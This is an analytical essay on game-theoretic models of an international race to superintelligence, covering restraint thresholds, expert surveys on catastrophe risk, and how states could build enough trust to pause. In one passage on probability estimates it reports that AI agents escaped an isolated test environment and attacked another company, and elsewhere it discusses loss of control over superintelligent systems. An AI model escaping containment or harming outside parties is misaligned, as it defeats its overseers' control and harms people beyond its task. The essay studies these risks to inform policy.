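For equal states, a rising cost of catastrophe leads from Preemption, below 1.6, through Trust to Safe Harmony, above 8.9. The picture is different when one state has a clear lead. Roussel and colleagues draw the thresholds as curves, and putting numbers into their formulas gives these values for a capability gap of 0.2, at which the leader would win 88% of races run at the same pace:

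| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Either of two equal states** | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| **Leader, gap of 0.2** | Any C | C above 1.35 |
| **Laggard, gap of 0.2** | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

When C is between 1.35 and 3.6, the game is Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races whatever the other does. Inspections and promises would not stop the laggard, because it already knows that the leader has paused and races to take advantage of that. Above 3.6, the laggard pauses too, because the leader is certain to pause and the prize is no longer worth the danger.

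The two states never play an assurance game along this path. By the same formulas, Trust disappears once the leader would win about 79% of races run at the same pace, which takes a gap of only 0.13. The paper doesn't point this out, but it means that in this model, shared danger creates an assurance game only between close rivals. Between unequal rivals, it can make restraint safe without requiring trust, or leave a cautious leader facing a reckless challenger.

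A smaller prize and greater uncertainty both favour restraint. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If technological uncertainty doubles to 0.2, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because the same corner-cutting then only doubles the odds of winning. Greater uncertainty therefore makes conditional restraint easier and narrows the range in which trust is the problem.

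### How far the thresholds can be trusted

Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a temporary halt, but in their formulas a paused state can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. A paused state wins 18% of the time against an equal that races, and the leader in the example above wins 62% of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. The formulas are a good description of slow development that has solved the control problem but a poor one of a moratorium, and they understate how much a state would give up by actually halting.

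This result depends heavily on the assumption of perfect safety after a pause. If a state that wins after pausing has a 5% chance of losing control, and everything else stays the same, including the speed advantage of racing, the restraint threshold for equal states rises from 1.6 to 2.7. At 10%, the threshold is 6.0. If nobody learns how to control the system during the pause, the risk after pausing is the same 15% as in a race, and no cost of catastrophe is high enough to justify restraint.

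The link between speed and risk is odder. Because B is the risk divided by the uncertainty, a race that is only slightly dangerous is also only slightly faster than a pause. The middle column below gives the restraint threshold for equal states under this rule. The last column breaks the link by giving a lone racer an 82% chance of winning at every level of risk:

| Risk from racing | Threshold if speed depends on risk | Threshold if speed is fixed |
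|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 | 37.8 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Under the paper's rule the threshold never rises above 4, even if racing is almost harmless. This limit follows from the assumption that states gain speed only by taking risks, so it doesn't show that the case for restraint survives very low estimates of danger. States surely gain some speed by skipping tests, but they can also go faster by buying more chips and hiring more researchers. If the rewards of racing come mostly from the added chips and researchers, the last column is the better guide, and the difference between a 1% risk and a 15% risk matters a great deal.

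The paper also gives both states the same C and treats it as a fact about the world. Roussel and colleagues leave rivals with different beliefs for future work, along with races that continue after one state has built superintelligence. They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters from researchers, opinion polls of Americans, and the safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024. These are signs of concern, but a threshold of 1.6 is a ratio, and none of this evidence shows how bad governments think losing control would be compared with losing the race.

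### Where a probability could come from

Engineers can estimate the risk of a familiar machine by counting its failures, but there is no such count for catastrophic loss of control over AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems aren't capable of it, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). There have been lesser failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts. Such incidents can reasonably change someone's estimate of the risk, but they don't show how often races end in disaster.

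That leaves expert judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of modern AI, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but he has also said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Roussel and colleagues chose 15% for their model as a reasonable figure given surveys with median forecasts of around a 5% chance of extinction and higher estimates for a broader class of disasters. No survey they cite produced the 15% itself. One of the higher estimates, a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), which reports answers they collected in 2012 and 2013, about a decade before ChatGPT.

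In 2023, Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), questioning 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one version of the question, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the mean pulled up by a minority who gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad.

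AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the same general question had doubled to 10% and that the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied. The survey probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because it found participants through conference papers and journal articles, which these companies now publish less often.

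Individual estimates vary widely around the averages. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by prominent figures ranging from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). Some of this variation may reflect how much people have studied the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many skilled machine-learning experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Results also depend heavily on who answers. The mean was 50.5% when the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. A tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

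*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the survey question, and the answers clustered around 10%. This is hardly independent evidence, because language models learn from published text in which the human surveys are prominent.

### What the surveys leave out

It is tempting to set the researchers' median of 10% beside the table of added probabilities and conclude that a state which values a catastrophe at 160 is exactly on the threshold. But the surveys ask for the total probability of disaster, averaged over every future the respondent can imagine. The restraint threshold concerns the difference between two particular futures, one in which states race and one in which they hold back. People with very different views of that difference can give the same answer:

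| Chance that states race | Risk if they race | Risk if they restrain | Survey answer | Risk that racing adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | None |
| 20% | 42% | 2% | 10% | 40 points |

Only the respondent in the last row thinks that racing adds more than the 10 points needed. The one in the middle row is equally worried about AI but has no reason to want a slower race. Real researchers seem to differ in a similar way. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and 34% said the same of slower development.

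*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) comes closer to comparing two futures. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see how others reasoned and then revise. Its 272 participants judged how severe the harm from 24 kinds of risk would be over five years under two scenarios. In one of them, governments and organisations take practical and affordable precautions. IDM reports that participants gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but only five if those precautions were taken.

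Precautions clearly matter in these experts' view, but a state could take affordable precautions and still race, so the comparison isn't between racing and restraint. The study also counts losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. A government might well accept an added 10% chance of such a loss for a better chance of leading the world in AI.

The survey respondents also don't decide whether a state races, and even those who fear disaster may not rank that fear first. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most. The c in RAND's table and the C in Roussel and colleagues' are the losses that a government perceives, and a government could read all of these surveys and still believe that its own engineers would keep control.

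## Deciding whether a bigger prize cancels a bigger danger

The restraint threshold depends on the size of the danger relative to the prize. A more powerful AI system would probably increase both, because it would be harder to control and would give its owner a larger advantage. If a more capable system doubles every stake in the running example, a shared loss of 24 and a speed gain of 16 become 48 and 32, and the game is still an assurance game. If the shared loss starts at 8 instead, it becomes 16 against a gain of 32, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Higher stakes change the type of game only if the danger and the prize grow at different rates.

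Katzke and Futerman argue that any prize big enough to motivate a race also brings enough danger to make racing a mistake. Their opponents argue that states would race for such a prize at almost any risk, because losing would be as bad as the catastrophe.

### What the case for racing assumes

Katzke and Futerman grant the two assumptions behind the case for racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage over states without it. The other is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about survival, a view called defensive realism. They argue that these assumptions imply three dangers.

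The first is war. A decisive advantage would have to overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival that understood this would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the racing state might avoid such an attack, none of them attractive. If the rival doesn't grasp what superintelligence means, it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it. If the state tries to hide its project, the electricity, chips and researchers it needs would give it away. If the rival doesn't attack because it expects to win, the race is so close that nobody has time for safety.

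The second danger is loss of control. If an AI system is powerful enough to give its builder a decisive advantage, the harm from losing control of it would be as severe as possible, since the builder's own armed forces could not stop it. Losing control would also be more likely. A lead is decisive only if AI improves so fast that rivals with slightly older systems can't respond, and at that speed developers have little time to find new methods of control when the old ones stop working.

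The third danger is that even a controlled superintelligence would concentrate power. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have the same advantage over its own country as over foreign ones, so an American project meant to protect liberal democracy could end it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that if any of these dangers has a non-negligible probability, each state would prefer to hold back as long as its rival did. (The payoff table in their paper seems to contain a slip. Read in the usual way, it makes restraint the best move even against a racing rival, which contradicts their text.)

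This conclusion holds only if the dangers lower T, the payoff from racing alone. The risk of a preventive attack lowers T, unlike most of the war risk in an ordinary arms race, because a restrained rival that believes it is about to lose everything has a strong reason to strike. Concentration of power lowers T for citizens and for officials who would lose influence, but a leader who expected to control the system might count that power as part of the prize.

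Loss of control is a mixed case, because very fast progress endangers a lone racer as much as anyone, but a state with no close competitor is under less pressure to skimp on safety. Aschenbrenner used this point to argue for racing, since a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to do more safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this plan assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead to improve safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

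Rendall and colleagues are also less sure than Katzke and Futerman about preventive war. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one attacking a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless. An attack would be more likely if the rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Rendall and colleagues note that the same complacency could lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control. Both the case for racing and Katzke and Futerman's reply assume that states are well informed, and the possibility of such complacency weakens that assumption.

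Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that the danger grows with the prize, but without an estimate of how likely loss of control is, they can't show that the danger outgrows the prize. A "non-negligible" chance of losing control is enough to outweigh the prize only for a government that has little to gain from winning beyond not losing.

### A smaller prize

*Against racing to AGI* also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, but mostly by doubting the prize. It starts from the payoffs that it attributes to supporters of racing and revises them twice:

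| | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border of an assurance game |

The first revision makes a mutual race worse without making it less tempting to race while the rival holds back. Only the second removes that temptation, and it does so by making the payoffs equal, so a state that is sure of its rival's restraint is indifferent between racing and holding back.

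The case for the second revision is that a decisive advantage may require a very large lead. A system one step ahead of a rival's may not be enough, even if one fifteen steps ahead would be. Large leads are also hard to keep. Spies can steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make it work. On a five-level security scale the paper cites, AI companies generally reach only the second or third level, and only the fifth would withstand a determined effort by a powerful state. A rival that is falling behind can also resort to sabotage.

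The paper could have lowered T for danger as well. It argues that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level before stronger ones replace them. This holds even if only one side races. A footnote adds that extinction may be substantially worse than domination by a rival, but the payoffs leave out this possibility. Including either consideration in the payoffs would push T below R and produce an assurance game.

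Adding this argument to Katzke and Futerman's at full strength would be a mistake, though, because doubting the prize also means doubting part of the danger. If no state can gain a decisive advantage, a rival has less reason to attack, and an uncontrolled system is less likely to overwhelm everyone at once.

### The suicide region

An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are even more afraid that the other will get it first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models this idea mathematically and finds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

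The model compares deploying an AI system first with letting the rival do so. Suppose the system is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other state. It has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and a catastrophe would cost each state 500. (These numbers are invented.) The two payoffs are:

deploy first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30

let the rival deploy: −0.2 × 500 = −100

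Deploying first has a terrible payoff, but letting the rival deploy first has a worse one. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the payoffs would be −130 for deploying first and −200 for letting the rival do so, and deploying first would still be better by 70.

The comparison leaves out the case in which nobody deploys. That case is worth 0, the benchmark that the paper itself uses to judge whether deployment is worthwhile. To complete the payoff table, suppose that if both states try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first:

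| Cost of catastrophe | R (neither deploys) | T (deploys alone) | P (both try) | S (only the rival deploys) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 60 | 25 | −10 | Deadlock |
| 250 | 0 | 20 | −15 | −50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 500 | 0 | −30 | −65 | −100 | Assurance game |

With these numbers, the suicide region and the assurance game both begin when the cost of catastrophe passes 350. They begin together because, in the suicide region, deploying is worse than having nobody deploy (R > T) but better than letting the rival go first (P > S), and those are the two conditions for an assurance game. The paper finds that a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region, so a worse catastrophe also makes mutual restraint an equilibrium in more cases.

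The paper doesn't draw this conclusion because it treats the rival's acceleration as a given. It states this assumption when contrasting its model with RAND's, in which states choose before a race has begun. The same assumption explains why it treats nuclear weapons differently. In a nuclear standoff, the paper argues, the prospect of a worse war deters a first strike because a state that waits survives. If the loser of the AI race gets nothing, the paper's formula for when a first strike becomes worthwhile is identical to its formula for when deploying AI is better than nobody deploying it. The two cases differ only in what the paper assumes will happen to a state that waits.

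It also argues that the leading state could wait and put safety first, even inside the suicide region, if reliable monitoring showed that the rival would be unable to deploy for a long time. The paper predicts that both states would start rushing as deployment gets close, and proposes that the winner share the prize. With an equal split in the example above, deploying first would be worth −70 and coming second −60, so neither state would want to go first.

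Danger can speed up a race when each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. It now loses 150 instead of 100 if the rival deploys, but still loses 30 if it deploys first. The paper calls the extra incentive of 50 a "saviour premium", and it doubles if the catastrophe is twice as bad. The state still prefers that nobody deploy, but it loses more if it trusts a rival that then races.

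Dasdan (2025), in the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, makes the stronger claim that a competitor does better by racing, whatever others do. He cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on controlling such weapons. But there is no risk that drones will escape and destroy the country that built them, so the example is weak evidence about a race to build a weapon that might.

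### When defeat is as bad as extinction

Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, and who compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Katzke and Futerman recall the opposite view, held by the physicist Arthur Compton. When he considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk.

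Compton's values make restraint easy. The hard case is a government that thinks defeat exactly as bad as extinction. Let victory be worth 100 to it, and defeat and extinction both 0. Suppose, as in RAND's model, that restraint means a slower race that somebody still wins, and that the slower race is safe. Each state then has an even chance of victory, so R is 50. A lone racer comes first 70% of the time, so T is 70 multiplied by the chance that it keeps control. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, T is 63 and the state races. At 30%, T is 49 and it prefers mutual restraint. The two are equal at

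risk = 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 29%

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if racing alone is riskier than that. The figure depends on how much speed improves the odds:

| Lone racer's chance of coming first | Risk above which mutual restraint is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the previous section's table, the figure for a catastrophe as bad as coming second was 20%. That calculation subtracted the loss from whatever the state had won. In this section, a state that has lost the race has nothing more to lose in a catastrophe, so catastrophe deters it less.

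Even this government has a limit on the risk it will accept, because a catastrophe would destroy its victory too. That limit is well above the median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment that researchers gave in AI Impacts' surveys. A government that took the slogan literally, and thought defeat worse than extinction, would tolerate even more risk.

In this case, a bigger prize can cancel a bigger danger only up to a point. As AI becomes more powerful, losing the race becomes more like extinction, and the threshold rises. It stops rising at 29%, when defeat is as bad as extinction, however large the prize becomes. If Katzke and Futerman are right that the most decisive systems would also be the hardest to control, the risk of losing control could eventually exceed 29%, though nobody knows at what level of capability.

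### Whether someone has to win

The 29% figure depends on the assumption that mutual restraint still leaves each state with an even chance of defeat. Katzke and Futerman consider a different agreement, under which neither state builds superintelligence. A government that cares only about survival would value a lasting halt as highly as victory, at 100. Racing against a rival that has stopped would at best be worth 100 minus the risk of catastrophe. Any such risk would then make restraint the better choice, even if defeat were as bad as extinction.

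An example in their own paper appears to show the opposite. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States waits, and it regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad. Building gives it a 90% chance of avoiding the worst outcome and waiting only 80%, so it builds. But it builds because it doubts China's restraint. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, waiting would give it a 95% chance of avoiding that outcome, and it would wait.

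Suppose instead that a state cares only about relative power, so that its security is its own capability minus its rival's. Two equally strong states would then each have a security of zero, as they would if a catastrophe reduced both their capabilities to nothing. Such a state would be indifferent between peaceful equality and mutual ruin, so it would accept any risk of catastrophe short of certainty for a chance of victory. No sane government is likely to care only about relative power, though these payoffs may describe competition over ordinary advantages.

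Real governments probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a state is sure to come first if it races while its rival halts, and it values victory at 100, a lasting halt at 90, and defeat and extinction at 0. It prefers restraint once the risk that racing causes extinction passes 10%. If it values a halt at only 50, because it badly wants to dominate, the risk has to pass 50%.

The choice also depends on how likely the halt is to last. Suppose a survival-minded government gives it an even chance of holding for good, and expects a safe race on equal terms if the halt fails. The halt is then worth 75, and the risk of racing has to exceed 25% to make restraint the better choice. If the halt has a 90% chance of lasting, the risk only has to exceed 5%.

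Which argument holds therefore depends on whether the states can reach and maintain a halt in which nobody builds superintelligence. If someone is bound to build it, the fear of defeat is a reason to race, and a more powerful system makes that reason stronger, up to the ceiling. If a halt is possible, the same fear is a reason to maintain it, unless a government wants domination more than safety.

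A halt may not last indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that the threat of sabotage could slow AI development for a time but not stop it permanently. A temporary halt could still be worth keeping if researchers used the time to learn how to control the AI systems built afterward.

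## Working out how much trust restraint needs

A government can value a lasting halt as highly as victory and still refuse to stop because it doubts that its rival will stop too. In the running example with a shared loss of 24, the payoffs are R = 60, T = 52, P = 36 and S = 20, so a state that restrains while its rival races ends up 16 worse off than if it had also raced. Crossing the restraint threshold makes restraint possible, but how likely it is depends on how confident each state must be that the other will restrain too.

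### The lowest sufficient confidence

Let q be the probability that a state gives to its rival's restraint. Compared with racing, holding back gains R − T if the rival also holds back and loses P − S if the rival races. Holding back is the better bet when

q × (R − T) > (1 − q) × (P − S)

The lowest value of q that is high enough is the required trust:

required trust = (P − S) ÷ ((R − T) + (P − S))

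With a shared loss of 24, restraint gains 8 if the rival reciprocates and costs 16 if it doesn't, so the required trust is 16 ÷ 24, or 67%. In RAND's payoff table, P − S always equals the speed gain g, and R − T equals c − g, so the formula shortens to g ÷ c:

| Shared loss (c) | Gain if the rival restrains | Cost if the rival races | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 16 | 89% |
| 24 | 8 | 16 | 67% |
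| 32 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 80 | 64 | 16 | 20% |

Just above the threshold of 16, a state has to be almost certain that its rival will hold back before it does the same. More danger reduces how certain it has to be, but never to zero, because a state that holds back alone always loses the 16.

Details that leave the type of game unchanged can change the required trust a great deal. If the loss of 24 occurs only when a state that raced comes first, a state gains only 0.8 from restraint when the other reciprocates and loses 8.8 when it doesn't, so the required trust is 92%. With the payoffs that Roussel and colleagues give two equal states, the required trust is 79% if the loss from a catastrophe is twice the value of a safe win, 48% if it is three times and 20% if it is five times. The required trust falls faster with the size of the loss than in RAND's model because a second racer adds to the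 danger, which makes racing back less attractive.

### The safer of two equilibria

Suppose a state has no idea what its rival will do and gives each move a 50% chance. It will hold back only if the required trust is below 50%, which in RAND's model means the shared loss must exceed 32, twice the speed gain. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the equilibrium whose move is better at these even odds "risk-dominant". When the shared loss is between 16 and 32, mutual restraint is better for both states, but racing is the safer move for each. For a state that counts a catastrophe as a loss of 160, racing would have to add more than 20 percentage points of risk to make restraint the safer move, twice the increase needed to make restraint possible.

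It isn't obvious that sensible players should choose the safer equilibrium when both prefer the other one. One argument for choosing the preferred equilibrium is that the players know they would agree on it if they could talk, so they can choose it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, find this unconvincing because it comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. They describe a bet that wins $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if that person declines. Both gain if both accept, but accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90% sure that the other will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson expect that many people would hesitate even if they could talk first.

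In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten ranked the equilibrium that is better for everyone above the safer one, but Harsanyi reversed that ranking in 1995. So theory alone doesn't settle what two states with a shared loss of 24 would do.

Talking is of limited use in an arms race. A state that secretly plans to race gets 52 if its rival holds back and 36 if its rival races, so it has a reason to promise restraint. An honest state would make the same promise, so the rival learns little from it.

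### How small doubts can start a race

The theory of global games, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small error, strengthened the case for expecting the safer outcome. Carlsson and van Damme's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) proves that in two-player games with two moves each, the players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero.

Suppose each state estimates the shared loss and could be wrong by up to 1 in either direction. A state whose estimate is below 16 races because it believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma. A state whose estimate is 16.1 slightly prefers mutual restraint, but it would need 99% confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back. It sees nearly an even chance that the rival's estimate is below 16 and that the rival will race, so it races too. A state whose estimate is 16.5 can work this out, and it also races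 because there is a large chance that its rival's estimate is low enough to make the rival race. The same argument applies to 17, then 18, and so on up to 32, where an even chance of the rival's restraint is enough. Two states could therefore both be sure that the loss is about 24, and both prefer mutual restraint, yet race because of a long chain of doubts about each other's doubts.

On RAND's payoffs, small doubts can force a race below 32 but can't force both states into restraint above it. The chain leading to restraint would have to start from a case in which restraint is best whatever the rival does, and RAND's payoff table never allows one. Models like Gan's do, because a second racer can add enough danger to make racing back a mistake.

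The chain of doubts could break because few officials reason through that many steps. Van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau's hunters, who gave no thought to the next day, were far less rational than the players in their proof. They also show that the result depends on the kind of doubt. Cooperation can survive if each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting an unusually tempting hare. Similarly, if each state sees a 5% chance that its rival's laboratories will make a discovery too tempting to give up, it can still be 95% confident of the rival's restraint, well above the 67% it needs. The chain starts only when the states are estimating the same uncertain quantity.

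The outcome also depends on what belief the states shared before making their own estimates. Lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare show that if this belief is precise enough relative to the private estimates, either equilibrium can result, depending on what the belief is. A public assessment of the danger that both governments accept might then promote restraint more than better secret intelligence on each side would.

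### More than two racers

Abraham and colleagues leave races with more than two players to future work. If one racer is enough to endanger everyone, the trust needed for restraint rises quickly with the number of players. Suppose five states could race, speed is still worth 16 to each, and the shared loss is 24. A state that holds back avoids the loss only if all four rivals hold back too, so it needs to be 67% sure that all four will. If the rivals choose independently, it needs to be about 90% sure of each one.

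| Number of states | Confidence needed in each rival (c = 24) | Confidence needed in each rival (c = 32) | Loss below which small doubts lead all to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 32 |
| 3 | 82% | 71% | 48 |
| 5 | 90% | 84% | 80 |
| 10 | 96% | 93% | 160 |

The last column applies the global-games argument to more than two players. Each extra state raises the figure by 16, the full speed gain, because it adds a rival that might judge the danger low enough to race.

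These results depend on how the rivals' choices are related. If the other four states all make the same choice, perhaps because they follow one another's lead, 67% confidence in the group is enough, whatever its size. van Damme and Carlsson compare four rules for choosing between equilibria, which give the same result for two players but generally different results for more. With five states, the rules select restraint only if the shared loss exceeds 32, 58, 80 or 256, depending on the rule. These thresholds differ because the rules rest on different assumptions about how closely the players' beliefs and choices are correlated, so no single figure deserves much weight.

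### Players inside a state

Abraham and colleagues also assume that governments guide the choices of their companies, but a rival might not. Suppose Beijing is 90% confident that Washington sincerely wants a pause, and 90% confident that each of three leading American companies would obey it. If these are independent, its confidence that nobody in the United States will race is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, just short of the required 67%. Its confidence would be the same if it had to trust four separate states and were 90% confident in each.

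Companies in one country are subject to the same laws, so their choices probably aren't independent. A government comes closer to being a single player if it has the power to stop any training run and enough staff to know about each one.

A faction within a country, such as a company's owners or a security agency, might gain much more from a fast project than the country as a whole does, while suffering the same loss in a catastrophe. If speed were worth 30 to such a faction, a shared loss of 24 would leave it in a prisoner's dilemma even though its country was in an assurance game. Reassuring a rival about the government's intentions would then not be enough unless the government could also overrule the faction.

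### Signals that cost something

If untrustworthy states can make the same promises as trustworthy ones, a state needs another way to show what it wants. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that it can take a risk that an untrustworthy state would not take. This works when trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd developed the idea in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. His main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose withdrawals from Europe in the late 1980s would have made little sense for a leader seeking expansion.

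Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other state would rather reciprocate restraint than exploit it. This differs from the probability that the state will hold back, because a trustworthy state may race out of fear. If a rival is 80% likely to be trustworthy, and a trustworthy rival is 80% likely to hold back, the chance of restraint is 64%.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe Kydd's model in detail. Two states play a game twice, usually for smaller stakes the first time, and neither knows whether the other is trustworthy. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another, object that no first step toward cooperation is the right size. A trustworthy state won't risk a large step, and even an untrustworthy state will take a small one to win confidence that it can exploit later.

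Kydd's answer is that some size in between always works, because both kinds of state lose equally from being exploited, but only the untrustworthy kind gains from exploiting others. The running example shows how. Let a trustworthy state perceive a shared loss of 24 and an untrustworthy one a loss of 8. Each loses 16 by holding back against a racer. If its rival holds back, however, the trustworthy state loses 8 by racing while the untrustworthy one gains 8. The first step then separates the two kinds of state if its stakes, as a share of the second step's, fall within these limits:

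| Initial chance that the rival is trustworthy | Smallest first step that works | Largest first step that works |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 18% |
| 20% | 22% | 43% |
| 40% | 50% | 150% |

Two trustworthy states that each give the other only a 20% chance of being trustworthy could therefore begin with an agreement about a third as important as the one they want. If both kept it, each would know that the other was trustworthy. In a laboratory test of the model, Yoder and Haynes found that such signals helped, but less than predicted, and that low initial trust made reassurance harder.

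In AI, which signals are costly depends on who sends them. A leader that offers to freeze capabilities gives up part of its chance to extend its lead, but a laggard might make the same offer just to stop the leader from pulling away. To send a costly signal, a laggard would have to give up something that helps it catch up. Governments can also send signals through domestic policy. In 1958, Gamal Abdel Nasser's crackdown on Egyptian communists encouraged American officials to repair relations with Egypt. A government that imposed expensive limits on its own AI companies might similarly reassure a rival.

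### Moving first and pledging conditionally

So far, both states have chosen at the same time. Suppose that one chooses first and the other sees the choice before responding. If the first state races, its rival will race too, and it gets 36. If it holds back, a trustworthy rival will match it, bringing 60, and an untrustworthy one will race, leaving it with 20. Holding back is the better bet if the chance that the rival is trustworthy exceeds

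(P − S) ÷ (R − S) = 16 ÷ 40 = 40%

When the states choose at the same time, the trust needed for restraint is 67%. It falls when one state moves first, partly because a trustworthy rival can see that the first state has held back and so won't race out of fear. The first state also can't expect to race alone, because if it races, its rival will too.

The first state's move has to be visible and hard to reverse, or its rival will still have to guess whether it will race. Showing restraint first doesn't help against an untrustworthy rival, which will take advantage of it. In the game of Chicken, the chance to move first makes matters worse, because the first state does best by racing and leaving the other to hold back.

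A conditional pledge removes the risk of going first. Each state promises to hold back, but only once the other has made the same promise. If the rival never signs, both race and the state gets 36, the same as if it had not signed, so signing takes no trust. With five states, the pledge could be set to take effect only when all five had joined, so that none was exposed while waiting for the rest.

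A conditional pledge solves the problem of who stops first, but an untrustworthy state would sign it too, in order to race while others held back. Each state therefore still has to be 67% sure that the others will keep their word.

Dividing the pledge into small steps reduces that exposure. Suppose a pause is split into ten equal stages, and each state continues only if the other kept its pledge in the previous stage. A rival that cheats at the first stage gains a tenth of the usual advantage and then faces a race. The trust needed to begin also falls to a tenth, from 67% to about 7%. Faster detection has a similar effect because it allows shorter stages. A patient cheat could wait for the last stage, when a tenth of the stakes would remain. But if one breakthrough would settle the contest, the stages can't be equal, and almost everything may depend on the stage in which it comes.

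### What repetition adds

RAND's repeated game deals with this problem. In an ordinary repeated game, the threat of later punishment can sustain restraint, but Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event that ends the game. A state that reaches AGI first by cheating is never punished. The threat deters cheating only to the extent that the race is likely to continue until the other side responds.

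Their grim-trigger policy, of racing forever once the rival has raced, lowers the required trust as well as the restraint threshold. Suppose that the rival will either follow this policy or race from the start, and leave out any returns from ordinary progress in AI. Then

required trust = chance that AGI arrives before a response × (g ÷ c)

| Chance that AGI arrives before a response | Required trust (c = 24) | Required trust (c = 8) |
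|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 20% |
| 25% | 17% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | Restraint impossible |
| 100% | 67% | Restraint impossible |

The top row shows how much repetition can do. Two states with a shared loss of 24 need very little trust to start holding back, since a state that guesses wrong can return to racing after one round. Even with a shared loss of 8, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma, restraint becomes possible with 20% confidence. (The grim trigger is unforgiving, however, so one false alarm would start a permanent race.)

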